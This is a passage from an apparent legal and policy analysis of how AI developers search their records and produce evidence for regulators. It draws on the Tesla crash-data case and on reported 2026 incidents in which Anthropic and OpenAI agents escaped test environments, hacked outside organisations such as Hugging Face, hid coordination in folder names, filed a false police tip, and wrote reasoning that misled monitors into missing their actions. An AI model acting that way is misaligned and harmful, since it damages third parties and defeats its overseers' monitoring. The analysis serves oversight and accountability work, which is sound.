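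The protocol can also substantially overstate recall, because it measures recall only among the documents left after keyword searches and other filters. It assumes that the two sides have already agreed that this collection is complete. If the keywords caught 70% of the responsive files and the reviewers then found 90% of those, true recall would be 63%, but the protocol would give 90%. If nobody had collected the network monitor's records, they would not appear in the calculation.

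Many lawyers dislike showing an opponent how they marked individual documents. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), who specialise in electronic evidence, were not surprised that the order attracted so much attention, given the disclosure involved. The order bound only the parties to that lawsuit, and neither the FTC nor the European Commission has to accept a similar check as proof of a good search. A developer could still propose one to FTC staff at their first meeting, when the method is easiest to change.

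### Why high recall can miss the document that matters

Recall counts every document equally. If a search has 90% recall and one particular memo is as easy to find as the average document, there is a 10% chance that the search missed it. With five such memos, there is a 41% chance that it missed at least one. Sampling probably won't reveal a missed memo, because a random sample of 3,000 from 900,000 files has a one in 300 chance of including any particular file.

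Important records may also be harder to find than average. The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, depended partly on a single file that a car had created automatically. A Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video and sensor data into one file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* describes Tesla's cars doing the same after crashes in general.

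When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not exist. The police officer who led the investigation testified that a Tesla technician had told him the file was corrupted, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*.

The plaintiffs' team eventually recovered the data from a forensic copy of the car's computer, but accounts differ on who did it. Electrek credits Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction expert hired by the plaintiffs. The Washington Post, as quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), credits a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the file within minutes. Possibly the hacker located the file and Moore analysed it. According to both accounts, the car's computer also held confirmation that Tesla had received the data.

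Tesla said in the lawsuit that it could not recover the data, and it denies hiding it on purpose. It also blames the crash on the driver, who admitted that his phone had distracted him. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Judge Beth Bloom later refused to overturn the verdict, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*. Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported its argument that the driver's recklessness caused the collision. The verdict concerned Tesla's responsibility for the crash, so it did not settle whether the company had made a reasonable inquiry.

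Suppose the company in a case like this had 10,000 responsive documents and produced all of them except the crash file. Recall would be 99.99%, and nobody could tell from that figure that the crash file was missing. An engineer who knew how the cars worked could have helped far more by explaining that every crash of this kind sends a file to the server. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) also quotes an expert, Koopman, on a small memory card behind the dashboard that keeps another set of the data.

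An AI developer could use the same approach for the June break-in. Before choosing any search terms, its lawyers could ask engineers which records an agent's run creates automatically, where each one goes, and what deletes it. They could then check that each expected record exists for that test: the transcript, the network connections, any alert and the resulting ticket. A missing item would need an explanation, even if no sample had turned up a problem. This works for incidents that staff already know about. Finding unknown incidents requires searching the AI transcripts themselves, which is harder.

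The developer should also expect others to hold part of the evidence. The Tesla file came to light because the plaintiffs had access to the car. If an AI agent breaks into a company's server, that company will often have its own logs of the intrusion, which a regulator can compare with what the developer produces.

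## Can a developer find every incident in its AI transcripts?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found every incident on its first attempt in 2026. Each searched its records after AI agents got out of test environments, and each later disclosed incidents that its first account had left out. The agents had reached outside systems either through an internet connection that should have been closed or by exploiting software flaws. The companies' public descriptions of their searches are the best evidence so far of how well the methods work, although outsiders have checked only parts of those descriptions.

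### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether any of its Claude models had done something similar. It searched 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

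By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had detected the break-ins, so a developer that relied on complaints would have missed them.

Nobody had read all 141,006 transcripts. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents looked through the records. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found more runs with internet access, which the July search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that these runs contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and was older than the other three.

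Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). An initial screen flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

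The July search had therefore found three of the four incidents known by September, a recall of at most 75%. Reading more of the 141,006 transcripts would probably not have found the fourth, because the January run seems to have been outside that set.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A further report on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered milder behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data that users normally pay for. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

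In one of the cases, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street the page mentioned. The page did not describe any suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

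The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had a copy of the tip all along but looked for it only after Anthropic contacted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

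Anthropic found the tip 19 days after it published the results of its 481-million-transcript scan. Either the run was outside that collection or the scan failed to flag it, and both are plausible. The scan looked for signs of internet access, but the model was supposed to have web access in this test. The model's instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. A search for break-ins could easily classify such a run as normal.

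More cases are likely. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic plans to disclose new ones as it scans more transcripts, including those from its own staff's use of Claude.

### OpenAI's widening account

In OpenAI's case the victim, Hugging Face, went public first, disclosing a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a cybersecurity monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity, but staff had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

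They made the connection on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Neither company could have been sure of the connection from its own records alone.

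OpenAI then added to its account of the incident for two months. By 29 July it had disclosed that its agents had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). The August report described an earlier incident, on 26 May, in which agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has no evidence linking that incident to the July breach.

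In September OpenAI told more third parties, including governments, universities and public bodies, that its models might have bypassed their security measures or made their services less available, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*.

OpenAI used AI monitors to examine the agents' behaviour in past training and evaluation runs. The monitors read the agents' written reasoning, actions and final outputs. OpenAI tuned them to catch more of the behaviour it had already seen in the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This tuning should help a company find similar cases, but it may do little to find other kinds.

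The independent check was narrower than OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the May activity and the cases behind the September notices. Charnock and colleagues note that the reviewers also could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

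### What a random sample can show

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic's staff had known nothing about the six and had read 10,000 runs at random, they would have read about 7.1% of the set. Each of the six would have had a 92.9% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance of missing all six would have been 0.929⁶, or about 64%.

| Runs read at random | Chance of missing all six | Reading time at 30 minutes a run |
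|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 64% | 5,000 hours |
| 55,000 | 5% | 27,500 hours |
| 141,006 | 0% | about 70,500 hours |

The 30-minute figure is invented and probably too low, since one of the six transcripts has more than 1,800 actions. The last row also assumes that the reader recognises an incident on sight.

Finding no incidents in a sample is weak evidence that none happened. If three in every 10,000 runs were bad, a random sample of 10,000 would still contain no bad runs about 5% of the time. Finding none in a sample of that size therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. A set of 141,006 runs could still contain up to about 42 bad ones, seven times as many as Anthropic found.

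Sampling works even less well on the larger collection. If staff had read 10,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the initial screen left unflagged and found no incidents, more than 140,000 of the rest could still contain one. The better reason for confidence in those transcripts is that they showed no trace of an internet connection, which an agent needs to break into an outside company.

The one-in-23,500 figure is also not the chance that the next test will go wrong. BTW Media points out that the 141,006 runs reviewed are not the denominator of a failure rate, because they differed in model, date, configuration and opportunity to get online.

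### Looking in the likeliest places

Incidents cluster, which makes them easier to find. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, so after finding one, staff could reasonably search the rest of that firm's tests first.

OpenAI also found a cluster. Its agents were working on a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used to plan the Hugging Face attack. Search Engine Journal reports that many of Anthropic's October cases also began with unclear or impossible tasks.

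If the same pattern held in a set of 141,006 runs spread evenly across tasks, about 31,000 runs would involve unsolved tasks, and each of the six bad runs would have a 93% chance of being among them. If staff drew their 10,000 runs only from those 31,000, the chance of missing all six would fall from 64% to about 12%. The developer would need a list of tasks that no model had solved, which it can compile from its own test scores.

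This approach can miss incidents that look nothing like the earlier ones. For example, the model that sent the false tip in Philadelphia had an easy task and completed it. A developer should therefore choose part of its sample at random, to have some chance of finding such incidents.

### What a screen can show

A classifier, which is software that sorts records into categories, can screen every transcript instead of a sample, but nobody sees the incidents it misses. If it catches 90% of incidents and finds six, the true total is probably about 6.7 (six divided by 0.9), so it may well have missed one. If it catches only half, the total is probably about 12.

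The 90% figure therefore has to come from a test on known incidents. Anthropic's wider scan caught all four incidents that the company already knew about, but a screen that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. To show with 95% confidence that a screen catches at least 90% of incidents, a developer would need to run it on 29 known incidents without a miss. Few developers will have 29 real ones. They could plant artificial incidents among the transcripts, though staff tend to invent the kind of incident they already have in mind.

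A two-stage screen like Anthropic's can lose cases at both stages, just as a keyword search followed by human review can.

A developer can also estimate how many incidents it has missed by running two separate searches and comparing the results. Suppose one finds six incidents, the other finds five, and four appear in both. The second search found four of the first search's six, so its recall is about two thirds. If its five incidents are two thirds of the total, the total is about 7.5. This estimate depends on the searches being independent. Two searches that both use Claude may well miss the same incidents, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate.

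Screens also flag innocent runs. If the reviewer of Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts had wrongly marked one in 1,000 as an incident, people would have had to read 9,200 false alarms. The problem is worst in hacking tests, where the model is supposed to attack things. Anthropic's ordinary misuse classifiers would have stopped all three incidents it reported in July, partly because they react to the instructions for any hacking exercise. They flag so much that Anthropic does not run them during such tests.

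### What defeats a search

A search can find incidents only in transcripts that someone kept. Anthropic wrote in July that it "generally" stores the records of its benchmark tests, so some may be missing. Repairs can also destroy evidence. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service where agents had been leaving messages for one another, which cleared the messages. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage first, so it could still study them.

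A developer may also have an incomplete list of what to search. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all workloads involving the family of models behind the incident. On 29 July they found and shut down another version that had seen little use. In July the agents wrote their messages in folder names, so a keyword search of the files' contents would have missed them.

**Unclear definitions.** OpenAI's monitoring caught several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the breach began four days later.

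Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better search software would not have solved that, because staff had the evidence. The people who saw the message board in May were not the leaders who handled the outage in July, and those leaders did not grasp how important it was. An incident ticket that recorded only an outage would have been accurate but misleading.

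Definitions also change the count. By September, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had found four incidents or seven runs. In one of those incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, so a count of affected systems would be higher. The October cases would raise the total again if "incident" included any unwanted action on a real website. Before a developer tells a regulator how many incidents it found, the two need to agree on what to count.

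**Misleading reasoning.** Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and AI monitors and human reviewers rely on it. In the software package incident, the model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran the transcript through one of the monitors it uses to review past records. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

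Anthropic also showed the same model each piece of evidence from the transcript separately, and the model classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly identified them as real in about 1% of cases. Similarly, in the January incident, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party, according to SecurityWeek.

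Removing the reasoning from every transcript can make a monitor miss incidents. In another of the July incidents, the model eventually wrote that its target was real and stopped. The monitor caught that case because of what the model had written and did not flag the model's actions alone. A developer would do better to screen each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have someone look at any run where the results differ.

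People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, partly because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. A developer that answers a regulator within weeks of an incident may later have to correct its explanation as well as the number of incidents it reported.

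### Virkkunen's complaint and the companies' replies

The companies' accounts support Virkkunen's complaint that AI firms are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and 72 days to find the false tip. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

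Her remark that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, since Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its own cases and told the organisations concerned before it published. In its July report, Anthropic stressed that its review was proactive and urged other AI developers to do the same. But it started that review only because of OpenAI's disclosure, so it might have found the incidents much later if Hugging Face had not published its account.

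Both companies are responding mainly by trying to catch incidents as they happen, which would also give them a dated record to hand over. OpenAI is using more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gets online. It reports that these reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its break-ins, and Search Engine Journal reports that new safeguards blocked all the October cases in Anthropic's tests. These tests used incidents Anthropic already knew about, so they give little evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of incident.

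A developer's internal monitoring also cannot cover tests that others run. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover the incident, and the company said it planned to assess the incident's transcripts separately.

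## When do a contractor's records count as the developer's own?

A developer must hand over a contractor's records if they are in the developer's "possession, custody, or control". Possession and custody mostly concern who physically has or looks after a record. Most disputes are about control, and US federal courts disagree about what it means. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer controls the records of its testers or data suppliers, so the cases below come from ordinary lawsuits. The civil investigative demand (CID) statute also uses "possession, custody, or control", so a judge enforcing an FTC demand would probably start from these cases.

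### The two tests

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, applied the legal-right test in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). The test covers only records that a company is entitled to get on demand. Companies that bought citric acid had accused its makers of fixing prices, and they subpoenaed the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand for records held by its Swiss namesake, which had worked for the makers' trade association. The two firms belonged to the same international network, but the court refused to order the American firm to produce the records because that firm had no power to make the Swiss one hand them over. The court reasoned that such orders would often be futile because the other firm could refuse.

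The practical-ability test also counts records that a company could get just by asking. Its leading case is *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes New York. A trial judge had dismissed a man's lawsuit because he did not produce records held by a Russian company with which he was involved. The appeals court overturned the dismissal, but wrote that a judge may order a party to produce documents that the party has the access and practical ability to obtain, if the other side cannot get them.

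That last condition matters a lot for regulators. The Second Circuit thought it fairly obvious that a party need not seek documents from an outsider if the other side can subpoena the outsider directly. The FTC can usually subpoena a contractor, so a developer in New York could argue that the FTC should get the records from the contractor. Judges do not seem to apply this condition consistently.

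Other federal courts are divided between the two tests, and some circuits have decisions applying each. A few courts use an intermediate test, under which a party with no legal right to a record must still tell the other side who has it.

The choice of court could therefore decide the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where the legal-right test applies. But the FTC can ask a court anywhere the company does business to enforce a civil investigative demand, and trial judges in Washington, D.C. have used the practical-ability test.

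### The argument over the second test

The Sedona Conference, a US research group of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes widely cited guidance on electronic evidence. In a 2016 commentary, it urged courts to drop the practical-ability test. It argued that the test ignores the legal separation between companies and is too vague for them to know in advance which outsiders' records they must preserve and search. It also argued that a judge could punish a company for failing to deliver records that their owner was free to withhold, or could not release without breaking a contract or a foreign privacy law.

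Defenders of the practical-ability test reply that the legal-right test is easy to exploit. A company that gets a supplier's files every week by emailing a request could stop asking once a lawsuit began, because no contract entitled it to the files. A careful company could leave that entitlement out of its contracts on purpose. The Second Circuit's condition also partly addresses the complaint about unfairness, because it limits the burden to records that the other side cannot get.

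The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. The legal-right test sometimes lets a company withhold evidence it could easily have obtained, while the practical-ability test sometimes holds it responsible for evidence it could not have obtained. The first mistake seems more likely with AI developers, because large developers are valuable customers and their contractors have good reason to cooperate. A contractor that fears blame for an incident has less reason to do so.

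### How the FTC's 2025 order handles the question

The FTC's 2025 order to chatbot companies covers anything in "Your possession, custody, or control", and defines "You" to include the company's agents, consultants and "other persons working for or on behalf of" it. Because a "person" can be a corporation, these definitions could make a data-labelling firm's files count as the developer's own, regardless of the terms of their contract.

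Another part of the order suggests the opposite. It instructs companies not to seek information from individuals, except in their capacity as the company's employees or agents, and that exception does not mention consultants. A developer with many consultants should ask FTC staff which reading applies.

The rule for affiliates is clearer. A company should not go looking for information held by separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates, but must provide whatever it already has or can reach, including through a central data repository. For example, if a developer's British subsidiary writes its own safety reports, they count if it saves them on a drive that the American parent's staff can open, but not if it keeps them on a separate server. This rule is more generous to developers than either court test, since a parent can normally order a wholly owned subsidiary to hand over its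 files.

The order's definition of "research" also includes third-party research that the company knows of and "has accessed". If one of the company's engineers opened a university team's study of its chatbot, the study would fall within the order's requests for research on harm, even if the company had no contract with the university.

A company that lacks some of the information must notify FTC staff, orally and in writing, within 14 days of receiving the order. It must list each question it cannot answer fully and the names and addresses of everyone who holds the missing information. If the order arrived on 1 October, this list would be due on 15 October, a month before the report itself. The rule resembles the middle version of the court tests, and the FTC can use the list to see whom to approach next.

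Few developers could write that list from memory. The purchasing department may know which firms the company paid, but only the engineers are likely to know that one of those firms ran the network for a test. The October 2026 CIDs may contain different instructions.

### What a standard contract provides

Under the legal-right test, the answer usually depends on the contract. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) contains the company's standard terms for contractors, including firms that supply crowd workers. The statement of work that describes each job can override these terms. Whether they govern any of Anthropic's outside testers is not public, but they show what a developer's contracts might include or omit.

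| Subject | Anthropic's standard term | Effect on the legal-right test |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Anthropic owns delivered work and any intellectual property created in connection with the contract | Strong claim to finished work, weaker claim to the contractor's working files |
| Inspection | The contractor must keep complete records relating to the contract, but Anthropic's right to examine covers only "Deliverables" | No stated right to see the contractor's other records |
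| End of the contract | The contractor delivers its work, including unfinished work, then returns and destroys Anthropic's material | A right to drafts, but the contractor's own copies disappear |
| Access logs | The contractor logs access to protected data and keeps the logs for at least 90 days | Older logs may not exist |
| Security incidents | The contractor tells Anthropic within 48 hours and shares the results of its investigation | A right to information about some incidents |
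| Legal demands on the contractor | The contractor may comply, but must give Anthropic notice where the law allows and cooperate reasonably if it objects | None, though Anthropic would usually hear about the demand |

The agreement also states that it does not create an agency relationship. That might help Anthropic argue that a contractor is not its "agent" under an FTC order, but the 2025 order's definition would still cover the contractor as a consultant or someone working for the company.

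A clause that requires a contractor to destroy records when its contract ends is risky once an investigation is likely. A developer that ends a testing contract after a break-in could trigger the deletion of evidence of the break-in. Before anyone sends a termination notice, the developer's lawyers should tell the contractor in writing to keep everything.

### A data-labelling firm's guidelines

Annotator guidelines are the instructions followed by people who label training data, such as when to mark a chatbot's answer about medicines as dangerous. A regulator might want them because they show what the developer taught its model to avoid. If the developer wrote the guidelines, it probably has its own copy and must produce it.

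The labelling firm may also have written training slides, a quiz for new workers, and answers to their questions. Under Anthropic's standard terms, Anthropic would own the copyright in slides written for its project. Copyright does not automatically entitle the owner to a copy, but the terms also require the contractor to deliver unfinished work when the contract ends, and Anthropic can end it at any time by written notice. A judge using the legal-right test might well decide that this is enough for the slides to count as Anthropic's records. A general handbook that the firm uses for every customer would stay the firm's property, and the developer would probably have no right to it beyond any part included in the delivered work.

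Raw labels are harder to get. If three of five workers rate an answer "safe" and two disagree, the developer may receive only the final label, "safe". Under the legal-right test, the two dissenting votes count as the developer's records only if the contract includes them in the delivery or lets the developer inspect the firm's files.

The firm would very likely send the votes to an important customer that asked, which would satisfy the practical-ability test. But if the firm is American, the FTC could demand the votes from it directly, and under the Second Circuit's condition the developer would not have to request them. If the firm operates only abroad, the FTC may struggle to reach it, and the developer may have to request the votes.

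### Raw runs from an outside testing firm

Anthropic already has the transcripts of its four break-ins, which happened in tests built by the outside firm Irregular, so it must produce any that a demand covers. Whether Anthropic controls a record matters when only Irregular has it. Such records might include the history of the network settings, Irregular's connection logs, and messages between the staff who set up the tests. They could show how the test environment came to be connected to the internet.

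If the statement of work lists configuration files and network logs as things Irregular must deliver, Anthropic has a legal right to them. If it lists only test results, the logs probably belong to Irregular. The standard terms would not give Anthropic access to the logs, because they require the contractor to keep records but don't give Anthropic a right to see them.

The clause on security incidents might help, but it is part of the rules protecting Anthropic's confidential information and personal data. An agent that broke out of a test and into a third party's server may not have exposed either.

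Irregular would normally have good commercial reasons to cooperate, which favours finding that Anthropic controls Irregular's records under the practical-ability test. After a break-in, its interests may change. Under the standard terms, a contractor must cover Anthropic's losses from outside claims caused by the contractor's negligence, so a testing firm that might be liable has a reason to refuse an informal request for its logs. A judge would then have to decide whether to assess Anthropic's practical ability to get the logs as it was before the incident or as it is now.

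Whether a contractor's records count as the developer's own may not matter if the contractor has already deleted them. A contractor that kept its access logs for only the 90-day minimum could have deleted those from the January incident by the end of April, months before Anthropic found the incident.

### METR's notes from inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question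 in public.

Notes that a METR researcher types on an Anthropic laptop and saves to an Anthropic drive are in Anthropic's possession, so neither test is needed. Producing them could still be awkward, because Anthropic's lawyers would have to read an evaluator's private notes about their own company to decide which ones the FTC had asked for. The two organisations could avoid this by agreeing that METR will search its own notes or keep them on its own machines.

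Notes on METR's machines would count as Anthropic's own records only if a contract clause gave Anthropic ownership of METR's working papers or a right to inspect them. Such a clause is unlikely. Anthropic's standard contractor terms treat everything a contractor develops as Anthropic's confidential information and bar public statements about the contract without approval. Those terms are hard to reconcile with METR's freedom to publish, so METR's arrangement must differ from them at least partly.

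Anthropic could ask METR for its private notes, but METR has an obvious reason to refuse, because outsiders would stop trusting an evaluator that handed them over. Anthropic has some leverage, since it grants METR access and could presumably withdraw it. Even so, the practical-ability test probably would not cover the notes.

The answer may differ for evaluators with less independence. CNA reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical parts of Anthropic's risk reports, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic must therefore see SecureBio's drafts, and it possesses the copies it receives. It also possesses any draft that METR sends it for redaction.

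Evaluators also hold copies of the developer's own records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an earlier review in which METR worked from a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. METR also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic must produce its own copies of these records if the FTC asks for them. If Anthropic has lost one, METR's copy could replace it.

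### A government institute's results

If the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic copies of the transcripts from its tests of Claude Mythos 5, those copies are Anthropic's own records. The same reasoning does not cover the institute's internal messages, network logs or unshared results.

A developer that lends a model to a government tester is not a paying customer, so the tester is unlikely to promise it ownership of the records or a right of audit. A clause on sharing results might still entitle the developer to a copy of every run, or only to a summary. Without such a clause, the tester's records almost certainly fail the legal-right test.

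The result under the practical-ability test is less certain. American courts have limited power over a foreign government's files, so the Second Circuit's condition would not protect the developer. The judge would have to decide whether the institute would hand over its logs if Anthropic requested them, and the institute would make that choice under British rules on official information. It might share the logs for safety research but not for an American investigation. The FTC could also ask the British government for the logs directly.

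An American institute's records would be simpler to get. Under section 48 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, federal departments must give the FTC their records about a company when the President directs them to. The FTC could then get the Commerce Department's AI test results without deciding whether the developer controlled them.

### Going straight to the contractor

The FTC can avoid all these questions by sending a civil investigative demand (CID) to the contractor, as it reportedly plans to do in the current investigation. Infobae reports that an FTC official described the investigation as industry-wide, but as of early December 2026, no demand to an outside evaluator appears to have become public.

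The FTC has not explained why its investigation covers METR, so it is unclear whether the agency regards the group as a witness or a suspect. Because METR is a nonprofit, the FTC has limited power to sue it, but the agency can still send it a civil investigative demand (CID).

METR would be a useful source because it ran tests, kept the transcripts, and saw documents that the public did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers' notes and unredacted drafts may therefore contain more than the published report.

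FTC staff would need METR's list of model codenames before they agreed on search terms for its files. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker the "playful-panda lab". A keyword search for "OpenAI" or "Claude" could therefore miss most of the discussion. METR also could not ask one manager to collect everything, because only the researchers involved in an evaluation can see the model's output.

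Such demands may discourage outside testing. Charnock and colleagues write that developers may hesitate to give evaluators access partly because of the legal risk if an evaluator uncovers improprieties. A developer that expects the FTC to collect its evaluators' files may share less with them or require them to leave their notes at its office. Evaluators may write less down, and a small nonprofit may have to spend its research budget on lawyers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance on how to handle legally compelled disclosure. This would make a demand less disruptive but would not stop the FTC from getting the files.

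The best available comparison comes from groups that rate news media. The FTC ordered GDI, a London-based group that rates the risk of online news sites, to produce 29 categories of documents dating back to its founding in 2018, including its internal research and methods, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. GDI told a court that the demand was retaliation for its views and had silenced it. In a similar case brought by the watchdog Media Matters, two appeals judges found that the FTC had not shown it was likely to defeat the retaliation claim, but they left it room to try again, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Another judge seemed doubtful about blocking an FTC demand to NewsGuard, another news-rating group, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*.

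Those groups complained that the FTC disliked their published opinions. METR could make the same argument only if it had evidence that the FTC was hostile to its reports, and the FTC would find it easier to defend a narrow request for the records of one hacking incident. The media cases do show that a broad demand can be very costly for a small organisation, even one that eventually wins.

So far there is little sign that the investigation has deterred AI developers from working with evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's new access 15 days after the FTC confirmed that its investigation included METR, and one day after the civil investigative demands went out. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations. This is weak evidence, since both companies had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators and would have been embarrassed to back out. Any effect would more likely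 appear in what developers let evaluators see and keep than in whether developers invite them.

With a direct demand, the contractor's records also do not pass through the developer's lawyers first, and FTC staff can compare them with the developer's own. The main drawback is that the developer will probably hear about it. A contractor on terms like Anthropic's must notify the developer of the demand and cooperate reasonably with efforts to challenge it, unless the law forbids this.

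### The European Union

Article 91 of the AI Act binds only the developer, so a European Commission official who wants a testing firm's logs has to ask the developer for them or hope the firm volunteers them. By contrast, EU competition law lets the Commission send binding requests to other companies that may have relevant information.

Neither American test applies under Article 91. If the developer's answer lacked the logs, the question would probably be whether it was negligent in leaving them out. The developer would have a reasonable defence if it had asked its testing firm for the logs, been refused, and told the Commission so, but a much weaker one if it had never asked.

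Article 25(4) deals with suppliers more directly, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The maker of such a system and any company that supplies tools, services or components for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, so this duty does not apply yet.

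An AI developer will often be the supplier in that arrangement. If a recruitment company builds its screening software on a developer's model, the developer must agree to provide what the recruitment company needs for its own records. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A data-labelling firm might also count as a supplier. An outside evaluator is less clearly a supplier, since its service is not part of the finished system.

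The Act has no matching rule for the developer of a general-purpose model and its own contractors, so the developer gets only the rights it negotiates. The Commission could argue that a developer was careless from the day it signed a contract for dangerous tests without securing a right to the logs. No court has considered that argument.

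## Who must produce records held by a cloud provider?

Most AI developers run their models on rented computers, and many also sell the models through the companies that own those computers. One cloud provider can therefore hold a developer's private files, its own logs about that developer, and other people's conversations with the developer's model. The two tests of control that courts apply to contractors also apply here, but who must produce a record depends mostly on what kind of record it is. The table assumes that the FTC has sent a civil investigative demand (CID).

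| Record | Must the developer produce it? | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own files on rented servers | Yes | The cloud provider, often in a form it cannot read |
| The cloud provider's own security and hardware logs | Only copies it has, or has a right to get | The cloud provider |
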